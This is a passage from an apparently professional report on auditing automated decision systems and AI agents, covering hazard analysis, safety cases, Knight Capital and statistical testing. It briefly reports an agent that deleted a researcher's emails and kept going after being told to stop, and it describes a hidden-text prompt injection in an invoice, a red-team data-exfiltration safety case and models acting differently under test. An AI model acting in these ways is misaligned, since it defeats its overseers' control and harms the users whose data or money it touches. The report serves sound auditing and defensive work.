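An automated check that replaces the reviewer can have the same problem. In the Claude Code experiment, an automated check blocked 89.0% of the dangerous commands and missed 116. The human testers had refused only 6 of those 116, so using both would have raised the catch rate to just 89.6%. If the testers' refusals had been independent of the check's, they would have refused about 16. An auditor should therefore measure *c* and *f* for an automated check, as for a person, and test whether it misses the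 same cases as the system it checks.

Automation also lets a fault do more damage before anyone notices. A fault that takes ten days to discover affects up to 500 payments if a clerk pays 50 invoices a day, and up to 50,000 if an agent pays 5,000 a day. In 2014 Michigan's agency recorded over 26,000 fraud cases, more than five times the yearly average, according to Michigan Public (2015). The Wisconsin Law Review reports that the fund that received the penalties grew from $3 million to more than $69 million in about a year. Anyone watching these totals could have seen the change, but the automatic findings continued until August 2015.

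An auditor has to ask how long the organisation would take to notice a fault and then to stop the system. Stopping it can fail too. Yan recounts that a safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting, but it started deleting messages from her inbox and carried on when she told it to stop.

Some unusual cases go wrong because nobody is there to notice them. Several letters that Michigan's agency sent to Mendyk came back as undeliverable while it was taking money from her wages and tax refunds. A person handling the file might have wondered whether she had ever received the questionnaire. Caetano, Davis and colleagues (2022), in *De-Risking Automated Decisions*, describe the discretion of front-line staff as a control that an organisation loses when it automates. The accountants' body ICAEW warns that many business processes depend on unwritten steps and common sense, which developers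 may not capture. An auditor can look for these steps by asking the people who used to do the work which cases made them stop and check.

Those people may not keep that knowledge for long. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how designers of industrial plants automate the routine work and leave operators to watch the machine and take over when it fails. The operators get less practice, but they need more skill than before because the failures they have to handle are difficult. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, where people rarely have to step in, may need the most investment in training. One AI user whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed had already noticed the effect: "my coding skills are getting rusty".

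Bainbridge's argument applies to systems that automate decisions because many of them still hand difficult cases to a person. An auditor can test the staff who take these cases by giving them a few complete cases to work through without the software. A test from the year of installation is weak evidence of the skills of staff who have hardly done the job since, or of new employees who never did it by hand.

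Responsibility also becomes harder to trace. When a person signs a decision, the auditor can ask that person for the reasons, although Green warns that such sign-off can shift blame from the managers who chose the system to front-line staff. In Michigan, the agency wrote the rules, one contractor coded them and another managed the project. In *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit ruled in favour of the agency's supervisors because the plaintiffs had not shown a violation of clearly established law. Claimants waited nearly nine years for a $20 million settlement, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024). Before a system goes live, an auditor can at least establish who may change its rules, who can stop it and who pays for its mistakes.

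Without a reviewer, an appeal may be the first time a person looks at a case. But appeals catch only the errors that people contest. In Michigan, appeals resolved 4,955 fraud cases from the MiDAS period, about 7% of the total, and most of the findings nobody appealed later turned out to be wrong. Many people had learned of the accusation only after the appeal deadline. A low appeal rate is therefore no better evidence of accuracy than a low override rate. The auditor should check whether notices arrive, whether people understand them and whether an appeal pauses the penalty.

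### Does automation bias make the distinction empty?

If people defer to machines this often, distinguishing decision support from automation may seem pointless. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, says that a human in the loop "is not always a meaningful mitigation", because nobody could sift through the thousands of data points behind some outputs. On this view, a company whose reviewer approves everything is running the same system as one with no reviewer.

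An audit tests a company's claim, and a company that reviews each decision makes a different claim from one that doesn't. Suppose two companies use software that is wrong in 2% of cases, and the criterion for both is a final error rate of at most 1.5%. The company with a reviewer can meet the criterion if the reviewer catches at least half of the errors and overturns no more than 0.5% of correct outputs, so the auditor has to measure the reviewer's performance, for instance by planting errors. The company without a reviewer can meet it only by improving the software or catching mistakes some other way, so the auditor has to look for evidence of that.

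If the first company's reviewer catches only 15% of errors, the claim fails, and the auditor should then examine the system as an automating one. But an auditor who assumed from the start that human review is worthless would also fail a company whose reviewer catches 60% of errors and whose final error rate of 1.3% meets the criterion.

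## What should the audit check, and how is the evidence assembled?

A company whose system acts without review will usually give the auditor a list of its safeguards. The auditor can confirm that everything on the list works and still not notice that the company never built a safeguard it needed.

In 2011, compliance staff at Knight Capital, a brokerage that carried out about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, listed the controls on its automated trading, confirmed that these worked and concluded that the firm met a new rule on trading risks. They did not consider what would happen if the program that sent orders to the exchanges malfunctioned. The program malfunctioned on 1 August 2012, and Knight lost more than $460 million, according to *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order settling the case.

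An auditor is more likely to notice such a gap by using hazard analysis, an engineering method that starts from the harm a system could do and works back to whatever would prevent it.

### Looking for unsafe commands

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis method developed by Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT. Older methods mostly look for parts that break. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes accidents in which every part worked as specified. On the Mars Polar Lander, the leg sensors gave false signals as the legs unfolded, which engineers knew could happen. The software treated the signals as a sign of landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

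STPA treats safety as a problem of control. A controller, which may be a program, a person or an organisation, gives commands and receives feedback about their effects. The analyst works through four steps:

1. List the losses to prevent, and the hazards (conditions that could lead to those losses).
2. Draw the control structure, showing who or what commands whom and what feedback comes back.
3. Find the commands that would be unsafe, and the circumstances that make them so.
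4. Work out what could cause each unsafe command, or make a safe command go wrong on its way.

The invoice agent described earlier may pay matching invoices up to €5,000 and must pass everything else to a clerk. The obvious loss is the company's money. But a small supplier that doesn't get paid may be unable to pay its own staff, so the analyst should list that loss too. The hazards are that the company sends money it doesn't owe, and that a valid invoice stays unpaid after its due date.

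An analysis can easily leave out losses that fall on outsiders. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, discusses the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud, based partly on risk-scoring software. Dobbe argues that analyzing how a false accusation affects a family would have led to safeguards, such as a proper way to dispute the accusation.

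In the agent's control structure, the agent commands the bank to pay and the bank confirms each payment. A finance manager sets the agent's limits and can stop it. STPA examines the manager's commands in the same way as the agent's, and looks for four types of unsafe command:

| Type | The agent pays an invoice | The manager stops the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | A valid invoice stays unpaid after its due date | The agent keeps running while it sends wrong payments |
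| Wrongly given | The agent pays an invoice that the company has already paid | The agent was working properly, and suppliers now go unpaid |
| Mistimed | The agent pays before the goods arrive | Most of the money has already gone |
| Wrong duration | A monthly payment continues after the contract ends | Does not apply, because stopping is a single command |

When a command includes an amount, that amount can also be too large, too small or in the wrong direction. For example, the agent might mistake a credit note, which records money the supplier owes the company, for an invoice and pay it.

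Leveson and Thomas call the four types provably complete, but the analyst still has to think of the circumstances in which each type could occur. An unsafe command belongs in the table even if a safeguard exists to stop it, because the safeguard may fail. The analyst then turns each entry into a constraint, such as "the agent must not pay an invoice that the company has already paid".

The last step is to look for causes. The agent might pay an invoice twice because the supplier sent it by both email and post, with slightly different reference numbers. The bank might make the transfer but its confirmation might get lost, so the agent tries again. Or a fraudster might copy a real invoice and change the account number. Each cause needs a different safeguard, and a test with two identical invoices would cover none of them. The agent might also make the opposite mistake and mark an invoice as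 paid although the bank had rejected the transfer. Leveson and Thomas say that controllers commonly assume their earlier commands worked.

Leveson and Thomas report that, in comparisons with older methods, STPA found every cause the older methods found and many more, at lower cost. But they are promoting the method, and they refer readers to workshop presentations for the details. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, caution that hazard analysis depends on the analyst's skill and experience. An auditor should therefore ask who took part in the company's analysis, and whether they included the clerks who used to pay the invoices. Sketching a hazard analysis before reading the company's also helps, because it is hard to notice what is missing from a document once you have read it.

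### Nine checks and their evidence

For the invoice agent, the analysis leads to nine checks. The left column gives one example of what each should prevent.

| What could go wrong | What to check | Evidence that would satisfy an auditor |
|---|---|---|
| The agent pays €48,000 instead of €4,800 | Operating limits | Test invoices just below and above €5,000, and one for €9,000 split in two |
| The agent pays a credit note | Recognition of cases outside the limits | A varied set of unusual documents, with the share that the agent passed to a clerk for each type |
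| The order database goes offline, and the agent pays without matching | Fallback | A test with the database disconnected, and the time that invoices then wait for a clerk |
| The agent changes a supplier's account number | Permissions | A list of the agent's permissions from the bank and the accounting system, and failed attempts to exceed them |
| A fraudster hides instructions in an invoice | Resistance to manipulated inputs | Attacks by someone who knows how the agent works |
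| The manager stops the agent too late | Stopping and reversing | A timed drill that counts the payments still going out, and the results of past attempts to recover money |
| A supplier loses money through an error | Repair for people harmed | Past errors followed through to compensation, including for other suppliers affected by the same fault |
| An alarm goes off and nobody responds | A named responsible person | An unannounced call outside office hours, and proof that this person can stop the agent |
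| An update changes how the agent matches invoices | Control of changes | A record of who made and approved each change, compared with the software now running |

A written policy is weak evidence for any of these because it shows only what the company intends. A limit, for example, needs something to enforce it. In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot drove into a truck crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. Dobbe quotes the US accident investigators, who found that the car's design let the driver use Autopilot in ways inconsistent with the manufacturer's guidance. An instruction telling the invoice agent not to pay more than €5,000 is also only guidance. A ceiling that the bank enforces is much better evidence, provided that the agent can't raise it.

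Checking whether the agent recognises unusual cases is harder, because the auditor has to think of cases that the developer didn't. Old invoices that made a clerk ask a colleague are a good source. The auditor should also count how many ordinary invoices the agent refers to the clerks. An agent that referred every invoice would never make a wrong payment, but it would be useless, and the clerks might start approving its referrals without reading them.

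The audit should check both what the agent can do with its present access and what it could do with access it might gain, a distinction made in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* by Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues. For example, the agent may be unable to edit a supplier's account number but able to email a colleague who will edit it on request. The paper also recommends an audit whenever someone proposes to give an AI system more ways to affect the world, even if the underlying model stays the same. This would apply if the company proposed to let the invoice agent negotiate with suppliers by email.

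The auditor should search for manipulated inputs in a similar way. Leveson and Thomas have analysts ask how an adversary could insert, fake, alter or intercept each command and each piece of feedback. For example, an invoice might contain white text on a white background telling the agent to use a new bank account. If the auditor tries this and the agent ignores the text, the test shows only that one attack failed. A better safeguard is a payment program that takes account numbers only from a verified list, regardless of what the agent has read. The auditor can then examine how numbers get onto the list instead of trying to guess every sentence that might mislead a language model.

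### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight's loss shows how several of these checks depend on each other. The firm had written new code for its order router, the program that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. A technician copying the code to the router's eight servers missed one. Knight did not require a second person to check the work.

The eighth server still held an old trading function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally stopped sending orders once it had bought or sold all the shares the customer wanted. In 2005 Knight moved the code that counted those shares and didn't retest Power Peg. The new code reused the signal that had once switched Power Peg on. On 1 August 2012, orders with that signal reached the eighth server and activated Power Peg, which kept trading without counting the shares it had already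 bought or sold.

In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades. Knight ended up with unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion, counting both the shares it had bought and those it had sold. Its eventual loss averaged roughly $10 million a minute.

Knight did have a $2 million limit on the account where the unexplained trades collected, but nothing connected this limit to the router, so the orders kept going out. The monitoring screen didn't display the limits, raised no automatic alarms and fell behind when trading was heavy. The firm also had no control that compared orders leaving the router with orders entering it. Such a control would have caught the millions of orders going out for 212 coming in. An auditor can ask the company with the invoice agent for the equivalent, a running comparison of payments leaving the bank with invoices due.

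At 8:01 that morning, before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system began sending emails to Knight's staff. The 97 emails mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. An auditor who checked only whether the system reported errors would have missed this problem.

Stopping the router was as hard as noticing the fault. Knight had no procedure for halting it and no guidance on when to disconnect it from the market, so technicians tried to repair it while it traded. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which activated Power Peg on those servers too. A drill might have taught them to disconnect the router before looking for the cause.

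Bloomfield and Rushby include in assurance the task of showing that any part of the software the requirements don't call for does no unacceptable harm. Power Peg was such a part. An invoice agent can have similar leftovers, such as a login from an early trial or a connection to a payment service the company no longer uses. Tests of the agent's normal work won't reveal them, so the auditor has to ask for an inventory of what is installed and what access it has.

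### What an annual review adds

Knight was already subject to a rule intended to prevent such losses. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) requires firms to review the effectiveness of their controls at least once a year, following written procedures, and to document the review. The chief executive must also certify each year that the controls comply with the rule.

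Knight carried out reviews, and its chief executive signed a certificate in March 2012, five months before the failure. But staff disagreed about whether some procedures required them to evaluate controls or only to confirm that the controls existed. The certificate stated that Knight had "processes" to comply, not that its controls complied, and the chief executive didn't notice the error. In October 2011, one of Knight's trading desks had accidentally used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that system and added an item to a checklist, but did not ask whether its other systems could also send wrong orders.

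Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, the first under the rule (SEC, 2013). It neither admitted nor denied the findings. The October incident may be the most useful part of the case for an auditor, because past incidents show how a company learns. The auditor can check whether the company looked for the same weakness elsewhere.

The EU rules are more specific. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), a firm that trades by algorithm must, among other things:

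- set limits on the price, value and number of orders before it deploys an algorithm;
- disable the system automatically after a set number of repeated executions, until a designated employee switches it back on;
- be able to cancel all its unexecuted orders immediately;
- generate alerts within five seconds of a relevant event;
- record when each material software change took place, what it was, who made it and who approved it.

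The firm must assess its systems, controls and governance every year. The risk management function writes a report, the firm's internal auditors, if it has any, audit the report, and senior management approves it. The firm must also test whether its systems can handle twice the highest volume of messages and trades from the previous six months. A company could adapt most of this for its invoice agent. For example, the agent might switch off after 20 payments to new suppliers in an hour and wait for the finance manager.

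ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), non-binding guidance from the EU's markets regulator, explains how such limits should work. A "hard block" stops an order, and traders must not be able to override it or get around it by splitting the order. A "soft block" warns traders but lets them proceed. ESMA also expects firms to compare the total of the small orders with the original order they were split from, in case the algorithm gets stuck in a loop, a check that Knight's router lacked.

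ESMA's briefing also warns that a series of small adjustments can add up to a material change that nobody has tested, which is a risk with AI agents too. ESMA wants regulators to look at how firms consider AI in their annual assessments. It expects a firm that uses an outside supplier's algorithm to be able to suspend it without the supplier's consent, and a company that buys its invoice agent from a vendor should be able to do the same.

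ESMA counts trading as algorithmic even if a trader approves each order, as long as a computer determined a parameter such as its price, timing or quantity. A tool that only alerts a trader to an opportunity doesn't count. The algorithmic trading rules can therefore apply to some systems that this report calls decision support, which seems sensible because people often approve outputs without catching the errors.

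A weakness of annual reviews is that firms mostly review themselves. *Market Access Rule*, published by FINRA, the US brokers' self-regulatory body, still lists firms that failed to document the annual review, for example because they kept no inventory of the systems and controls reviewed. An auditor should ask for that inventory and compare it with the hazard analysis. At Knight, the comparison would have shown that nobody had reviewed the risk of a malfunctioning router.

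### From evidence to a safety case

An auditor may have hundreds of test results, permission lists and records, and a safety case is a way to explain what they show together. Bloomfield and Rushby describe its three parts. Claims are statements about properties of the system or its surroundings. Evidence consists of observations, measurements and experiments. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the smaller claims, and those claims together to the main one.

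One branch of the invoice agent's safety case might have this main claim: "This version of the agent will not send money to a bank account that the company has not verified." It could rest on four smaller claims:

| Smaller claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| A separate payment program rejects any account that is not on the verified list | A review of the program's code, and attempted payments to other accounts | The program accepts a number in an unusual format without checking it |
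| The agent cannot change the list | Permissions in the accounting system, and failed attempts using the agent's login | The agent asks an employee to change the list, and the employee agrees |
| Staff verify each new account by calling the supplier on a number they already hold | Phone records, and false requests sent by the auditor | A fraudster got the supplier's phone number changed first |
| The agent has no other way to send money | The bank's list of logins that can make payments, and a list of company cards | The agent finds a card number in an old email |

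The argument is that money could reach an unverified account only if the payment gets past the payment program, the account gets onto the list, or the money takes another route. The smaller claims cover these three possibilities. If the auditor finds a fourth, the argument fails even if all the evidence is sound. If an attempted payment gets through, the argument may still be valid, but the evidence contradicts one of the claims. By separating these two kinds of failure, the auditor can tell the company what it has to fix.

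This branch does not cover whether the agent pays the right amount or whether a verified supplier delivered the goods. Each of these needs its own branch, with statistical evidence where an occasional error is tolerable.

Most of the example relies on an ordinary program rather than the AI, which Bloomfield and Rushby recommend where possible. Traditional assurance requires a nearly complete understanding of how a critical component works, which they consider infeasible for machine learning. They would therefore surround an AI component with simpler "guards" that block dangerous outputs, so that the safety case assumes little about the AI. They accept that many systems will need some combination of guards and assurance about the AI itself.

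A guard can only stop the dangers it can detect. A simple program can compare an account number with a list, but it can't determine whether a photographed delivery note is genuine. A guard for that may need its own AI model, which the auditor would find as hard to understand as the first one. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest layers of different guards, with the simplest at the end. In the invoice example, an AI model could look for forged delivery notes, and a fixed daily ceiling on payments could limit the damage when it misses one. The hazard analysis should cover the guards too, because they can create hazards of their own. For example, a guard that wrongly blocks a supplier's account may leave a valid invoice unpaid.

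### Safety cases for driverless cars and AI models

Guards can be difficult to build for driverless cars. A guard against collisions has to detect other road users, which generally requires machine learning. Dobbe suggests instead using a vision system only in situations where its errors can't create a hazard. The safety case must then show that the car can detect when it is leaving those situations and can stop safely.

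UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, requires a safety case. It lists many topics the case must address but doesn't prescribe particular tests or a pass mark, so the developer must justify its own criteria, and an independent assessor examines the argument. The method developed by the UN's vehicle regulators relies less on a single document. It combines an audit of the manufacturer's safety management with tests in simulation, on tracks and on public roads, and with reporting on vehicles already in service. It makes sense to examine both the manufacturer and the car, because a manufacturer with good procedures can still build a car that brakes too late, and tests of the car may not reveal that the manufacturer handles updates badly.

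Safety cases for general-purpose AI models are less developed. In January 2025, researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, sketched one for a hypothetical AI agent that works inside an AI company. Its main claim is that the agent will not succeed in smuggling out sensitive data, even if it tries. The evidence comes from a test in which a red team (people who play the attacker) builds a version of the agent that does try, and the developer measures whether its safeguards stop that version.

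The argument depends on the red team's agent being at least as good at smuggling data as the real one, and on the safeguards working as well in use as in the test. Neither is easy to establish. Auditing an invoice agent is simpler, because a payment to an unverified account appears on a bank statement, whereas copied data may leave no obvious trace.

### Do safety cases encourage wishful thinking?

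Leveson is also a prominent critic of safety cases. She argues that people who have to show that a system is safe tend to fall into confirmation bias, looking for evidence that it is safe and overlooking or explaining away the rest. In hazard analysis, their task is the opposite, to find the ways the system could cause harm.

The standard example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. In September 2006, one caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, finished the year before. In the official review, published in 2009, Charles Haddon-Cave concluded that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because the type had flown for 30 years. It had become a paperwork exercise and missed serious fire hazards that a careful analysis should have found.

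Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases, however. He proposed renaming them "risk cases" and making them shorter and easier to understand, with the people who operate the equipment doing more of the work. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that a strong case should survive a deliberate attempt to refute it. In the invoice example, the column on what would defeat each claim serves this purpose, especially if someone other than the author fills it in. A company can also do the hazard analysis before writing the safety case, so that the case's author has to address a list of dangers they didn't choose.

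These replies show how a safety case could be written to resist confirmation bias, but they don't show that companies will write one that way. Knight's compliance staff didn't write a safety case, and they still looked mainly for confirmation. The bias seems to come from asking people to certify their own work, whatever kind of document they write.

If the company's files show that a safety case has gone through six versions without anyone adding a hazard, lowering a limit or withdrawing a claim, its writers had probably decided the system was safe before they described it. The auditor should then spend less time reading the case and more time trying to get a wrong payment past the agent.

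## How much testing does a claim of safety need?

Suppose the criterion for the invoice agent is at most one wrong payment in 10,000, and an auditor gives it 1,000 test invoices, all of which it handles correctly. An agent with three times the allowed error rate would still do this about 74% of the time, so the result is very weak evidence that the invoice agent meets the criterion.

To work out how many invoices would be enough, let *p* be the chance that the agent gets an invoice wrong. Assume that *p* is the same for every invoice and that one error doesn't make another more likely. The chance of *n* correct results in a row is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The auditor wants the largest *p* that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run. By convention, that is the value at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

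(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3, and for small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*. So:

*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

This calculation, which statisticians call the rule of three, gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. After 1,000 clean invoices, the bound is 3 in 1,000, thirty times the company's limit. Lowering the bound to 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean invoices.

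Each failure raises the bound, because the auditor now looks for the *p* at which so few failures would occur only 5% of the time:

| Failures in *n* trials | 95% upper bound | Trials needed to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 ÷ *n* | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.7 ÷ *n* | 47,000 |
| 2 | 6.3 ÷ *n* | 63,000 |
| 3 | 7.8 ÷ *n* | 78,000 |
| 10 | 17.0 ÷ *n* | 170,000 |

The parties have to choose the row before the test starts. If the auditor plans 30,000 trials but extends the test to 47,000 whenever there is one failure, an agent exactly at the limit has about a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%. Further extensions would raise that chance.

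Requiring a run without errors can also fail good agents. An agent that errs once in 20,000 invoices has half the error rate the criterion allows, but only a 22% chance of processing 30,000 invoices without an error. If the parties instead agree to test 170,000 invoices and allow up to 10 errors, the same agent has about a 76% chance of passing.

### Failures too rare to test for

For the most dangerous systems, a claim of safety needs more trials than anyone can run. Aviation authorities ask for fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours for some aircraft equipment. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, estimate that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

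NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test a system that is allowed to fail once in a billion ten-hour flights (*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, 1993). Such a system runs for about 10 billion hours on average before it fails. With 10,000 copies running day and night, testers would wait an average of 114 years to see a single failure, and one failure is too few for a good estimate.

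Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that receive inputs rarely but process them quickly. If a system gets one input a month and each takes a tenth of a second to test, the expected test time falls to 16 days. The invoice agent is closer to this case than to a flight computer. If it needs a minute per invoice, 20 copies can process 30,000 test invoices in about 25 hours. But someone also has to check whether each result is correct, which often takes longer than producing the result.

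Littlewood and Strigini approach the problem by asking what an observer should believe after watching a program run. For someone who starts with no opinion and sees *t*₀ hours without a failure, the chance that the program survives another *t* hours is:

*t*₀ ÷ (*t*₀ + *t*)

The chance of surviving as long again is therefore one half. By the same reasoning, after 30,000 invoices without an error, the observer should give the agent an even chance of handling the next 30,000 without one. A company that pays 5,000 invoices a day would get through 30,000 in six days.

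An observer who starts with a favourable opinion needs less testing, but the conclusion then depends mostly on that opinion. In Littlewood and Strigini's example, the requirement is an even chance of running a million hours without failure, and the testers can run only a thousand hours of tests. They would essentially have to believe that the system met the requirement before they began testing. That belief would need its own evidence, such as a very simple design, which is one reason safety cases do not rest on test results alone.

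In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) look back at the argument and deny that they ever set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. The limit depends on the system and on how much testing someone will pay for. Faster computers have since made very long simulated tests affordable, so the doubt is now whether the simulation is realistic and whether the program that marks the answers is right. If that program detects only half of the agent's wrong payments, 30,000 passes support an upper limit of 1 wrong payment in 5,000, rather than 1 in 10,000.

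Road deaths are much more common than catastrophic aircraft failures, but still rare per mile. In the United States in 2013, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles of driving. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, worked out how far driverless cars would have to go to match that rate or beat it:

| What the developer wants to show, with 95% confidence | Miles |
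|---|---|
| The death rate is no higher than for human drivers, if nobody dies in the test | 275 million |
| The death rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion |
| A death rate 20% below the human one, with an 80% chance that the test detects the difference | 11 billion |

The first row uses the rule of three again, dividing 3 by the human death rate. A fleet of 100 cars driving around the clock at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover the miles in the first row and about 500 years to cover those in the last. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not show by test driving alone, before putting the cars on sale, that the cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so the first-row figure for injuries is only 3.9 million miles.

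### What Waymo's miles support

According to Waymo, its taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, almost the distance in the first row. They had 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. At the human rate, they would have had about 1,023 such crashes instead of about 182, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

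Waymo's cars had about 3 crashes that caused a serious injury or a death, compared with about 58 for human drivers over the same distance. By the table above, three events are compatible with a true rate as high as 7.8 over that distance, which would still be about 87% below the human figure. These counts are slightly less reliable than those for all injuries, because Waymo takes the severity from police reports and marks it as "unknown" if it can't get the report in time.

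Waymo does not report deaths separately, because its cars have driven too few miles for a statistically significant result. At the national rate in Kalra and Paddock's report, about three people would have died over that distance. Even with no deaths, the record would fall just short of the 95% standard, and one death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles. The national rate is also a rough comparison, since it includes freeways, motorcycles and heavy trucks.

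The fall in serious injuries makes a fall in deaths likely but doesn't prove it, because fatal crashes may differ from those that injure people. Waymo also cites simulations of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results depend on how accurately the simulations reproduce the crashes.

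Any percentage of this kind also depends on the human baseline. Waymo uses police records and mileage data from the counties where it operates, counts only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road its taxis use, and leaves out freeways. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its taxis drive most. It also counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because a collision between two human drivers puts two vehicles in the human data, while a Waymo crash usually involves only one Waymo. Nationally, there are 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, so using the crash rate as the baseline would make the taxis look much worse.

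Location alone makes a large difference to comparisons with human drivers, who have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo's rate in San Francisco is 90% below the human rate there, but would be only 66% below the human rate in Phoenix.

The least certain step is an adjustment for injury crashes that nobody reports to the police, which Waymo takes to be 32% of the total. The adjustment changes the size of the reduction, but there would still be a reduction of about 74% without it.

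The baseline also includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. This is reasonable for estimating how the taxis change the number of injuries, but it doesn't show how they compare with a sober, attentive driver. Waymo compares its software with such a driver in other research, but says nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state, so it can't calculate a crash rate for them. An insurance study of 25 million Waymo miles used a stricter baseline, people driving recent car models, and still found 90% fewer injury claims.

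The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an independent research body, found a smaller difference. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports the institute's result as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people, over roughly 50 million Waymo miles. The institute counted all crashes from 2021 to 2024 that were serious enough to report to the police. Waymo's rate was higher than that of human drivers in one of the four markets, Austin, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). Waymo's own data, which cover injuries and run to June 2026, show 84% fewer in Austin. An auditor who relies on either number should state which crashes it counts, and for which years and places.

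### A trial with fixed thresholds

Waymo collected its evidence from taxis already carrying passengers, but the makers of IDx-DR had to produce theirs before clinics could use the software. IDx-DR examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, eye damage from diabetes that can lead to blindness, and indicates whether a primary care clinic should refer the patient to a specialist. It was the first diagnostic AI that the FDA authorised to work without a clinician interpreting the images.

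*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the trial behind that decision. The company locked the software before the trial began and discussed the thresholds with the FDA. Ten primary care sites enrolled 900 people with diabetes who had not been diagnosed with the eye disease. Ordinary clinic staff took the photographs after four hours of training. For comparison, certified photographers took better and wider images, which an independent reading centre graded.

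The researchers could fully analyse 819 participants, of whom 198 had the disease in more than a mild form. Sensitivity is the share of these that the software flagged, and specificity is the share of the others that it cleared:

| Measure | Threshold | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85% | 87.2% | 81.8% to 91.2% |
| Specificity | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3% to 92.7% |

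Both results are above their thresholds. But the interval for sensitivity extends below 85%, so the trial does not show with 95% confidence that the true sensitivity is that high. The trial's formal statistical test must have used a lower threshold, since Abràmoff and colleagues report that even a sensitivity of 80.7% would have passed. A trial with the same result would have needed roughly 890 patients with the disease for the whole interval to be above 85%. An auditor agreeing on a threshold with a company should therefore settle whether the estimate or the lower end of the interval has to exceed it.

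The 80.7% figure comes from a worst-case calculation that auditors could copy. Forty participants had no grade from the reading centre, and the researchers assumed that the software was wrong about all of them. Another 33 had a grade, but the software rejected their photographs as too poor to use. Ten of these 33 had the disease, so a clinic needs a fallback for patients whose photographs are rejected.

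The software flagged all 16 patients with the most advanced form of the disease, but with so few cases, the upper bound on the share of such patients it would miss is still 17%.

### Why raw counts mislead

An almost identical version of IDx-DR had a sensitivity of 97% in the laboratory, about ten points higher than in the clinics. Abràmoff and colleagues attributed the difference partly to the photographs taken by clinic staff and to a stricter reference standard, which could reveal swelling that the software's images did not show. The laboratory set also reflected the usual mix of patients less closely.

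The formulas above apply only if the test cases resemble the real ones. Suppose 1% of the company's invoices are unusual, for example handwritten or in a foreign currency, and the agent gets 5% of these wrong. Its overall error rate is then at least 5 in 10,000, five times the limit. If the auditor's 30,000 invoices include none of the unusual kind, the agent may get every one right.

Fraud is even harder to represent in a test, because a fraudster who finds a trick that works will use it again. An AI model may also act differently when it detects that it is being tested, and running more of the same kind of trial would not correct for this.

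Software updates cause a separate problem. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, Strigini (2025) defends Kalra and Paddock's conclusion but notes that their calculation assumes "invariance in a system and the way it is used". Waymo's 271.3 million miles combine all its software releases, so they describe the service's history rather than the version on the road today. Waymo accordingly assesses each new release separately before putting it on the road, and doesn't use the crash figures to decide whether the release is safe enough.

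Littlewood and Strigini point out that a fix may introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much damage the new fault could do. The only direct way to gain confidence in the fix is to see the changed program run for a long time without failing. A company that pays 50 invoices a day needs 600 days to collect 30,000 results, and by then its supplier may have replaced the underlying model more than once. The company therefore has to rely on test invoices, which it can run again after each update.

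The successor to IDx-DR shows how a company can handle a large change. It uses a cheaper handheld camera that takes one image per eye instead of two. According to *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*, the company ran a new study instead of relying on the first trial. The study took place at eight primary care sites in 2023, and the company registered the endpoints publicly.

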